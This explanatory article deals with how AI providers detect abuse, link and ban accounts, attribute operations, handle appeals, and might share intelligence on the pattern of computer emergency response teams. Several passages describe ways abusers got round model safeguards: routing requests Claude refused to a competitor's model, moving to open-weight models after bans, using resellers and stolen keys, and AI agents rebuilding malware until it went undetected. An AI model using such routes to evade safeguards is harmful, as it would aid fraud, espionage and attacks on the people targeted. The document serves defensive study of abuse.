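# Cross-border cooperation among AI model providers on detecting abuse and closing accounts

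## What abuse of AI models is, and why it crosses borders

In cross-border cooperation on AI abuse, companies that run AI models work with one another, and with authorities in several countries, to find people who use the models for crime or covert state business and close their accounts. Cooperation is needed because a company can shut out the abusers it sees, but the same people often hold accounts with its competitors, live in a country whose police the company never deals with, and do their harm in yet another. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began publishing reports on such cases in 2024, and other large American companies do the same. Much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from these reports, in which companies describe their own successes.

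### How people reach a model

A model provider is a company that lets others use an AI model it runs. The simplest way to use a model is through an app such as ChatGPT, where a person opens an account and types messages. Software developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to the model and receive its answers. The provider identifies them by an API key, a secret string of characters, and bills them for what they use. Many businesses get the same models from a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that rents out computing power and also offers AI models. Resellers buy access and sell it on, some without the provider's permission.

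How much a provider learns about a user depends on how that user reaches the model. An app user leaves an email address, a network address, usually a payment card, and the conversations themselves. A reseller's account can hide many users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, another American provider and the maker of the Claude models, describes one account that relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Stolen API keys also make users harder to identify. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, so the traffic mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners.

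What a provider can do about an abuser depends on where the model runs. A closed model runs only on the servers of its provider or a partner, so the provider can refuse the abuser's next request. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. The developer never receives the requests and has no access to withdraw. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to get round its safeguards. An abuser who switches to an open-weight model may not lose much capability, since the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The report's next edition found misuse of open-weight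 models harder both to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

One subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on local models on the agency's premises, so the ban cut off the builder's access to Claude without affecting the platform.

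### The main kinds of abuse

Anthropic sorts its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 into seven areas, or six if biology counts as weapons work.

- **Cyberattacks:** Intruders use models to find weak points in networks, write malicious software and sort what they steal. At one software company, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters needed only hours to get from first access to bulk theft.
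- **Fraud:** Swindlers use models to invent people and documents, and to keep up conversations with victims in languages they do not speak.
- **Influence campaigns:** These are efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. An advertising agency in France used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites, whose politics changed with the paying customer.
- **Surveillance:** Security services and their contractors have models compile files on dissidents, religious leaders and other people they want to watch.
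- **Weapons work:** A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software with Claude for a rocket that it then test-fired, apparently without success. Other users sought help with research that could make viruses more dangerous.
- **Distillation:** This means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique, but providers' terms usually forbid it to competitors. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a covert campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba.

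In distillation the injured party is the provider and the abuser is a rival, which complicates any plan for rivals to help one another.

Nobody outside the companies can say how common this abuse is. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI models, but it too is based on what Google itself sees.

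### What one provider can see

A dating-app fraud in Anthropic's collection shows how little of an operation each company may see. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people whom the studio paid to appear on video calls, and a third model produced the profile pictures. The provider of that image model would have seen requests for portraits, which are hardly suspicious. Even Anthropic could see little of the fraud in any single conversation, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app and the payments happened elsewhere. Anthropic banned the accounts and told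 the other providers what it had found.

In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI wrote that threat actors (the people behind an attack or abuse) may use different AI models at different points in their work. Its example was a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI saw the plan and the reports, but had to search the open internet for the campaign itself.

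Other cases are similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported a growing number of abusers who seemed to use several models, including a probably Russian network that had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video generators. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operators in a later case used ChatGPT mostly to describe their work to superiors. One platform in Anthropic's biology cases served virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, and it automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave hacking exercises to another American company's best model and had Claude grade the answers.

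A provider can sometimes see much of an operation. In a romance scam that OpenAI named Date Bait, the staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports that gave, for each victim, their own estimate of the last sum they could extract, which they called the "kill" value. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. OpenAI could largely work out the firm's structure from its accounts. It could not confirm the losses, because the persuasion took place on Telegram and the money moved through banks and payment wallets. So a provider can know an operation in detail and still not see the victims' side of it, or any accounts that the same people hold elsewhere.

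### Where the providers and the abusers sit

Date Bait involved at least three countries. The scammers were very likely in Cambodia, the victims in Indonesia and the provider in the United States. An Indonesian detective would have had to turn to an American company for the account records and to Cambodia to pursue the scammers.

The providers cluster in a few places. As of late 2026 the large ones are these:

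| Where | Providers (and their best-known models) |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), SpaceXAI (Grok), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
| China | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai (GLM), Xiaomi (MiMo), MiniMax, SenseTime, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu |
| Europe | Mistral AI, in France |

Most of the Chinese companies, and Mistral, publish the weights of at least some of their models. The first seven Chinese companies listed are also the seven that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude without permission. An American provider that discovers a scam ring with accounts at Alibaba would therefore have to warn a company that it may be blocking.

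Location is also easy to fake. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so customers there reach it indirectly. Unauthorised resellers that serve China, called "transfer stations" in the trade, open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Moonshot's requests reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An account may appear to be in a country only because the last machine that relayed its traffic was there.

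### Four acts that people confuse

When a provider announces action against an operation, it may mean any of four things. The first is an account ban, in which the provider ends a user's access for breaking its rules. The provider can do this alone and need not tell anyone else.

Sharing intelligence means passing checked information about abusers and their methods to another provider. Providers often share indicators, which are pieces of data that help to recognise an abuser, such as a network address, a payment card or a recurring prompt. Some large American developers share intelligence through a non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. The recipient still has to search its own records and decide whether to close any accounts.

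In a legal request, police or a court ask for data that the provider holds, and the provider must work out whether it is required, allowed or forbidden to hand the data over. In a referral, the provider warns the police without being asked.

Public statements tend not to distinguish between these. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a romance and investment scam that was probably run from around Poipet, on Cambodia's border with Thailand. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, which is intelligence sharing. OpenAI then banned the accounts and gave indicators to "industry partners and relevant authorities". Giving them to partners is also intelligence sharing, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI volunteered the data to the authorities or answered a request. The difference matters because a company that volunteers a customer's data has to justify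 the disclosure itself, while one that obeys a valid order is carrying out somebody else's decision.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A romance-scam group works from a country outside the European Union and the United States, and its victims live in Germany. The group holds 50 accounts with an American provider, which it uses to write and translate messages to the victims, and 50 with a French provider, which it uses to make up profiles and forge documents. It pays for all 100 from the same small set of payment cards. Neither provider knows this, since each sees only its own customers. The victims pay by bank transfer, and some go to the German police. After both providers have closed accounts, the group downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers in another country.

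The elements of the invented case are ordinary. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts, likely in Cambodia, that wrote fake job offers in six languages, including German, and the dating-app studio divided its work among providers in much the same way. The people operating the accounts are harder to classify. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar and whose instructions gave him four days per victim. In the Poipet accounts, OpenAI found records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that mentioned detention and attempts to escape. Some of the 100 accounts in the invented case may likewise belong to captives.

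## Linking accounts to one abuser and deciding to ban them

A provider that wants to warn others about an abuser first has to work out which of its own accounts belong to that abuser and how sure it is of the link. OpenAI and Anthropic describe this work in outline, and their published cases add some detail.

### From a flag to a ban

Most cases start with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (models trained to sort text or images into permitted and forbidden), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. Users and outsiders can also report abuse. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) describes an investigation of a Russian network that posted articles in three languages. The first clue was indicators in a threat report by Meta.

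A flag shows only that some text resembles abuse. A request for a blackmail letter may come from a novelist, and a request to break into a network may come from the company that owns it, so a person usually reviews the flag next. In its report for 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, OpenAI wrote that software keeps a history of each account's violations and sends warnings, while trained staff typically review the violations that can end in termination. Warnings make sense for careless customers, but a warning would alert an organised abuser that the provider had noticed.

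The reviewer then has to find out whether the account is linked to others. Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that used each ChatGPT account once to improve a piece of malicious software, then abandoned the account. Each account would have shown only a single programming question, so an investigator had to link them to see the project. Five kinds of trace can help investigators do this.

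| Trace | What it can connect | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Accounts with one payer | Thieves use other people's cards, and one firm may pay for many employees |
| Device | Accounts opened on one computer or browser | Software can imitate a new browser for every account |
| Network address | Accounts used from one place | Strangers share offices, mobile networks and VPNs (services that relay traffic so that the user appears to be elsewhere) |
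| Timing | Accounts that start and stop together, like a shift | A whole time zone keeps office hours |
| Repeated prompts | Accounts that work from the same instructions | People copy popular prompts from the internet |

Serious abusers try to keep device and network traces from linking their accounts. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's collection of cases mass-produced accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The criminal routed connections through ordinary households, gave each account its own browser profile, paid services to solve CAPTCHAs, automated the confirmation emails and identity checks, and stored the finished accounts for later use.

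The work itself is harder to disguise. Members of a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 shared tools, servers and campaign records, which tied their accounts together. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates each had their own tools, and Anthropic linked them because they shared an approach and aims. This link is weaker because an imitator could show the same pattern. Linked accounts can also look different from one another. In Date Bait, the Indonesian romance scam, OpenAI found staff typing prompts by hand alongside an automated chatbot.

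Traces are much stronger evidence in combination. Suppose the American provider in the invented case has 20 million accounts, and the scam group connects through a VPN that one customer in 10,000 uses. A search for that VPN returns the group's 50 accounts and about 2,000 innocent ones, so only about 2.4% of the results are the group's. If the provider also requires that an account be active only during the group's nine-hour shift, and one innocent customer in 20 meets that condition, about 100 innocent accounts remain and the group's share rises to a third. Also searching for a peculiar instruction that one customer in 10,000 uses would reduce the expected number of innocent accounts to 0.01. This arithmetic assumes that the traces are independent, but often they are not. For example, the customers of one VPN may well live in the same time zone. Matching against another company's data, whose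 quality the provider cannot check, adds further errors.

The provider needs a record that outlasts the banned account. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose consumer accounts Anthropic has banned can still log in to export their data or delete the account, so an investigator would want the evidence stored elsewhere before the ban takes effect. A useful record separates what the provider saw (a card, a login time, a prompt) from what it inferred, and notes who decided on the ban and when. An appeal reviewer, a detective or another provider can then check the reasoning.

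### How sure an attribution can be

Attribution means saying who is behind an activity. Saying that 20 accounts belong together is a modest claim. Saying where the users are is harder, naming them is harder still, and naming the government or company they work for is usually hardest.

Some abusers reveal who they are. OpenAI connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such criminals (*Cyber Operation*, 2025). Anthropic learned even more about the operators of GTG-10007. It placed them in Changsha, in southern China, identified two as undergraduates, and knew that one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. But it is unclear whom they were working for. Their software collected military and policy documents of the kind a state would want, and they scanned foreign governments, but the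 break-ins they carried out by hand were all against victims in China. Anthropic calls this espionage, and it may be, but students building a portfolio could have left much the same evidence.

GTG-20006 is a better test of attribution because a second company saw the same operation from another side. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and went after the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and altered their DNS records, which direct browsers to the right server. This sent guests' traffic to the group's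 own machines, which offered them fake updates.

One operator was a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft uses that name for a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's cautious wording means that what it saw fits the public account, but might also fit another Russian group.

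Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published in July 2026, describes the hotel Wi-Fi campaign from the victims' side. Microsoft assigns it to Storm-2945, which it regards as a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, on several grounds:

- The group used device code phishing, in which a victim types a code into a genuine Microsoft sign-in page and thereby logs the attacker in. Another Midnight Blizzard sub-group had used this throughout 2025.
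- It extracted email through the same Microsoft interface.
- It approached people through commercial messaging apps.
- It chose similar victims.

Microsoft also noticed a resemblance to a DNS operation by a different group, Forest Blizzard, and decided against that explanation.

Anthropic and Microsoft both describe hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, fake updates, device code phishing for Microsoft 365 accounts, and software that stops a victim's security product from updating. Anthropic lists "CloudSyncSvc" among the group's malicious software, and Microsoft found a program running under the name "Cloud Sync Service" and a control panel called "CloudSync Console". Anthropic also identifies the method as the one in Microsoft's report. The companies were very probably watching the same people.

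The match is weaker evidence of whom those people work for. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help in the investigation, so the two findings are not independent. The link to the SVR also depends on three claims: that GTG-20006 is Storm-2945, that Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard, and that the governments are right about Midnight Blizzard. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 73%.

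Uncertainty about who is responsible doesn't have to delay a ban, because the provider's rules forbid anyone from breaking into a ministry. Attribution matters later, when the provider decides whom to warn and what to tell the public.

OpenAI faced the same limits in the two campaigns it exposed on 8 October 2026, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. The Dark Clark operators were in Russia, where OpenAI offers no service, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they connected through VPNs. Their conversations revealed more than their IP addresses did. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that they had ChatGPT write reports on wage scales and on hiring and firing at the Social Research Center,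 a supposed think tank in Latin America. OpenAI concluded from this that they probably ran the centre rather than merely worked for it. It did not name a Russian agency. The operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation, which suggests a connection but does not establish one. The Iranian accounts were behind at least seven invented journalists and almost 100 published articles, and OpenAI said only that they resembled a commercial operation working for hire.

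Reports to a boss are hard to rely on as evidence because the writer has a reason to exaggerate, so OpenAI looked for effects outside its own records. For example, it found that the Bolivian government had publicly denied a story from a fake audio clip, in which a supposed water company employee said that the state was about to cut off La Paz. On OpenAI's six-point scale of impact, where few campaigns score above 2, the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4.

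Front organisations also make it harder to decide which accounts to ban. The Social Research Center presented itself as a centre for studying the Indian diaspora. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its local researchers seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that their employers were Russian. A provider that closed every account connected to the centre would have punished these researchers too.

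### Ban at once, or watch first

Once a provider has found some of the accounts in a group, it can close them immediately or leave them open for a while to find the rest.

The main argument for an immediate ban is that attackers can work fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. If a provider watches attackers like these for a week before banning them, they have another week to steal. An early ban can also stop a project before it does much damage. OpenAI judged that it had caught ScopeCreep, its name for the work of the Russian-speaking group that used each account once, in what looked like the early stages, according to a passage from OpenAI's 2025 report quoted by the security news site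 CISO2CISO. Partners took down the online repository that held the malicious code, and the quick action may have limited the harm.

There are also reasons to keep watching accounts before banning them. A ban reveals which accounts the provider has detected, and the remaining members of the group can then change cards, VPN and wording, making earlier traces less useful for finding them. Longer observation may also reveal the targets, so that somebody can warn them. But the provider would be knowingly supplying a tool to people who are using it to rob others, and would find that hard to explain to a victim who lost money in the second week of observation.

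Suppose the American provider has found 14 of the scam group's 50 accounts and needs two more days to find the other 36. If it waits, all 50 accounts run for two more days, which makes 100 account-days of fraud. If it bans the 14 now and the search still takes two days, only the other 36 keep running, which makes 72. An immediate ban is therefore better unless it alarms the remaining users enough to stretch the search beyond about 2.8 days (100 divided by 36). A provider can estimate from earlier cases how much a ban slows the search. This rough calculation assumes that all accounts do equal harm and that the banned users do not return.

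A provider can limit harm while it links accounts. Much of the linking uses stored records, so an investigator can search old payments and logins without letting a new fraud happen. A provider can also leave an account open and refuse its harmful requests, although the abuser may then turn to another model, as happened with the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi. In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified and added monitoring to catch related ones later.

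The case for an immediate ban is close to decisive for break-ins and data theft, because the damage is fast and irreversible. With slower frauds and influence campaigns, a provider has room to watch the accounts for a short, fixed period first. Outsiders can rarely judge how a provider chose between banning and watching. Johnson, for example, dates the Bolivian clip to May 2026 and OpenAI's announcement to October but gives no date for the bans, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI was watching the accounts in between.

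### What 832 banned accounts show

A provider can also learn what to look for from the accounts it has closed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. For each one, Anthropic summarised the activity, identified the techniques used, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

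Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Security teams more often multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. This score uses addition so that a user who has built working malicious software but has not yet attacked anyone still scores high. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

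Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of 832 accounts (67%) used AI to prepare attacks. The full analysis shows that these 560 accounts developed malicious software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second.

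The number of techniques an account used and its technical skill do little to help a reviewer identify dangerous users. Both correlated only weakly with the account's risk score (0.27 for techniques and 0.28 for skill, with skill taken out of the score). In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed espionage group had Claude carry out most of an attack by itself. The group scored 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts. A system that ranked users by how many suspicious things they asked for would have put it near the middle.

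The percentages may not apply to abusers in general. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned because it had enough detail on them, and the sample excludes abusers it never caught. Writing malicious software leaves plain evidence in a conversation, which may make it easier to catch than other abuse and so inflate the 67%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also treat each account as one "actor", so a person with five accounts could be counted five times unless someone had already linked them.

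### Appeals and wrongful bans

Every method of linking accounts will sometimes catch the wrong person, such as the rightful owner of a stolen API key. Most published evidence of such mistakes comes from appeals, and Anthropic gives the fullest figures. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. An earlier report, also cited as Anthropic (2026), gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and No AI Lockout, a campaign site for people who have lost accounts, reproduces the company's appeal figures for that period. Anthropic (2025) covers the second half of 2024. The percentages in the table are calculated from these counts.

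| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and reversals rose about 25-fold. This may reflect a collapse in accuracy, but the totals combine very different kinds of bans, including those for breaking the terms of service and for using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. A single reseller can account for thousands of bans. Anthropic does not divide the total by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million banned accounts belonged to fraudsters or hackers, or which kind of ban was mistaken more often.

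The reversal rate also differs from the rate of wrongful bans. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 of the bans in early 2026 were wrong, or 0.37%. If the people who never appealed were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number could be well inside that range, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a scammer with many spare accounts. But some innocent people give up, and some guilty ones appeal because they lose nothing by trying. Reviewers can also reject valid appeals, so the figures don't show whether a low reversal rate reflects careful bans or careless reviews.

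OpenAI publishes less data to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests and child-safety reports for early 2026 but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI files separate EU figures, but the number of suspensions in them is not the number of closed accounts. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, warnings count as suspensions, and one piece of content can produce several actions. More data may follow, because ChatGPT has passed the 45 million monthly EU users at which stricter duties apply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*.

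Social media offers a rough comparison. Maynard, a blogger who worked through the official EU data for late 2025, found that large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints whose outcome they disclosed. Anthropic's 10.6% does not show that it makes fewer mistakes, because those complaints come overwhelmingly from a handful of services such as TikTok and Facebook, and an AI provider bases its decisions about accounts on different evidence. Independent checks are also hard to get. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms do not supply the content it needs to review the decision.

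Some errors never enter the appeal figures, because a provider that restores accounts automatically may record no successful appeal. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked about reports that a bug had closed accounts and that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation. The reply acknowledged a known issue that had wrongly deactivated some accounts. A local news item, *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, told readers to expect automatic restoration.

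### The invented case: 50 accounts

In the invented case, software at the American provider flags an account that has translated the same plea for a customs fee into German 11 times in a week, each time with a different name at the top. A reviewer reads the conversations and finds a script that moves from affection to a planned visit to a parcel held at the border. The account's payment card also pays for 13 others. All 14 accounts open their sessions with the same instruction to write as a widowed engineer and never mention video calls.

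A search for that instruction finds 41 more accounts. Five belong to a dating-advice business whose staff copied the text from a forum. They pay with a company card, work different hours and never ask anyone for money, so the reviewer leaves them alone. The other 36 use the group's remaining cards and work the same shift as the first 14, bringing the total to 50. The investigation takes an afternoon and uses only records the provider already holds. The provider has no reason to keep watching, so it closes all 50 accounts within the same minute to prevent members from warning each other.

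The record lists the cards, login times, instruction and sample messages, along with the names and bank details that appear in the messages. It describes the link between the accounts as nearly certain and the group's country as probable, based on working hours and language. It does not attribute the accounts to any named person. Two days later, one user appeals and writes that he typed what his guards told him to. The reviewer upholds the ban because the account served the fraud regardless of who was typing, and adds the message to the record as possible evidence of a crime against him. Meanwhile, the group's 50 accounts at the French provider, paid for with the same cards, remain active.

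## Setting up a channel: the example of computer emergency response teams

The American provider in the invented case knows which payment cards the scam group uses, but it has nobody to tell at the French company. People who defended computer networks had the same problem in 1988, and solved much of it by setting up computer emergency response teams (CERTs), also called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). Each team handles security incidents for a country, sector or organisation and trades warnings with other teams. The technology industry has since built two narrower systems, one for terrorist material and one for child sexual abuse. Both publish figures on their members' participation.

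### From one worm to a worldwide forum

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It slowed or stopped an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but some sites had disconnected for safety and could not receive the emails that explained the fix.

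DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, responded by creating the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which Houle (2007), in *FIRST*, calls the first CSIRT. The Department of Energy opened its own team on 1 February 1989, according to LLNL's *1988 Morris worm internet's first cyberattack*. Other teams followed, but differences in language, time zone and technical standards made it hard for them to work together, according to the history published by FIRST, the forum that the teams later founded. The history singles out the "Wank worm" of October 1989, which spread an anti-nuclear slogan through the networks of NASA and the Energy Department.

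Computer emergency response teams founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, in 1990. NIST's *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993) described it as a coalition of government and private organisations in North America and Europe. FIRST had 188 members in 41 countries by 2007 and has since grown to 442 members in 90 countries, according to BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response*.

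Regional groups formed alongside FIRST: TF-CSIRT in Europe in 2000 and APCERT in Asia and the Pacific in 2003. The European Union then wrote cooperation into law with its first directive on network and information security (NIS), adopted in 2016. The directive required every member state to have a CSIRT and joined these teams in a CSIRTs Network, with the EU's cybersecurity agency as secretariat. A second directive, NIS2, replaced the first in 2022 and kept the network. A state's team belongs to this network by law, whereas a team that wants to join FIRST has to persuade the existing members. But the law cannot ensure that teams share information openly. Under the 2016 directive, a team could decline to discuss an incident if doing so might harm an investigation.

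### Contacts, vetting and distance from the police

A warning does little good in a general inbox. If machines in South Korea attack a Spanish bank, Spain's response team can write to South Korea's, which knows the local internet companies and speaks their language. Good measurements of the time this saves are scarce, but INHOPE, a network of national hotlines that receive reports of child abuse images, offers a hint. INHOPE's *Annual Report* gives removal times as short as 1.4 days where a local hotline exists and as long as 41 days where none does. These are extremes rather than averages, and countries with hotlines may also have stricter laws and more helpful hosting companies, so the hotlines probably explain only part of the difference.

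The sender also needs to know that the recipient is competent and honest. FIRST leaves this judgement to its members. Two of them must nominate a new team, and at least one must visit it, according to HostingAdvice's *FIRST Empowers Incident Response Teams to Fight Emerging Security Threats*. A sponsor who vouches for a careless team loses standing with the other members, so sponsors have a reason to inspect teams carefully. Reputation matters for sharing information too. Many teams mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels, from red to clear, tell recipients how widely they may share the information. No court enforces the labels, but a team that leaks a red message can expect to receive fewer of them.

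Teams also try to keep some distance from police and intelligence agencies, because victims of a break-in are more open with a team that will not prosecute or exploit them. Scherlis, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who recalled the events of 1988 for Communications of the ACM, said the first CERT had to be a "safe focal point for collaboration", where institutions could share what they did not want to make public. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not attack one another's emergency teams or use their own teams for attacks.

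This distance is often small in practice. Britain merged its national teams into the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2014, researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, ran an experiment that could unmask users of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The FBI subpoenaed the results and used them to find a suspect, as a federal judge confirmed in 2016. Any body that stores identifying data about AI users in the United States could be subpoenaed in the same way, whatever its members had promised one another.

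AI providers could copy the contact points and the sponsorship with few changes. If the 18 large providers named earlier agreed on contacts and rules pair by pair, they would need up to 153 agreements, while a forum would have to admit only 18 members. The visits would be harder to copy, because a visiting rival would see how its host detects abuse and perhaps how it detects distillation. Neutral staff could make the visits instead.

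The kind of information shared is a bigger difference. A CERT mostly shares information about a victim's machine, and the owner is usually glad of the help. An AI provider would be sharing information about its own customer, drawn partly from private conversations, and the customer would object. Providers therefore have more to justify each time they share something, and the sponsors' trust in one another does not show that the customer has been treated fairly.

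AI providers don't need a new body for some cases. When a provider learns from a hacker's conversations that somebody has broken into a government ministry's computers, it can warn the CERT in the ministry's country. But CERTs usually don't handle romance scams, since nobody has broken into a computer.

### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots followed, and for about three weeks a flood of junk traffic knocked government, bank and news websites offline. Much of it came from hijacked computers in other countries. Estonia's national team, CERT-EE, was about a year old and very small.

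CERT-EE could filter traffic at the Estonian border, but only foreign network operators could cut off the machines sending it. Teams in Finland, Germany, Israel and Slovenia helped. European network engineers also happened to be meeting in Tallinn that May. Large internet companies abroad already trusted some of them, and these engineers passed on the Estonians' requests to block particular machines. Operators in other countries could not quickly check CERT-EE's list of addresses, so they relied on a colleague they knew to vouch for it, much as a sponsor vouches for a team applying to join FIRST.

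Estonia officially asked Russia for help under the two countries' treaty on mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state obtains evidence for another, but Russia refused. An Estonian court eventually fined one student. The response teams had only needed to know which machines to block, not who was behind the attack. Similarly, the French provider in the invented case could search for a payment card without knowing who the scammers are.

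Estonia was a favourable case for the networks because everyone could see the harm and the foreign operators lost nothing by blocking a hijacked computer. An AI provider that closes accounts because of a rival's report may lose paying customers, and it cannot see the harm from outside the rival's service.

### Free riders and excluded members

FIRST's membership figures show how far the network reaches, but not how often its members help one another. Members of any such network have an incentive to take more than they give. Suppose that preparing a warning costs an AI provider €300 in staff time and saves each of the 17 others €50. If all 18 send one warning, each spends €300 and saves €850. A provider that sends nothing while the other 17 do still saves €850 and spends nothing. When fewer than six of a contributor's 17 partners also contribute, the contributor loses money and has a financial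 reason to stop.

Participation is low enough to make this a practical concern. In Lantern, the child-safety programme of an industry body called the Tech Coalition, 8 of the 26 enrolled companies shared signals in 2024. In 2025, 15 of 31 did, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. In the terrorism database, members had commented on only about 2% of the entries by the end of 2024. Some inactive members may have had little to send, and others were still connecting their systems, so the level of non-participation is only an upper limit on free riding.

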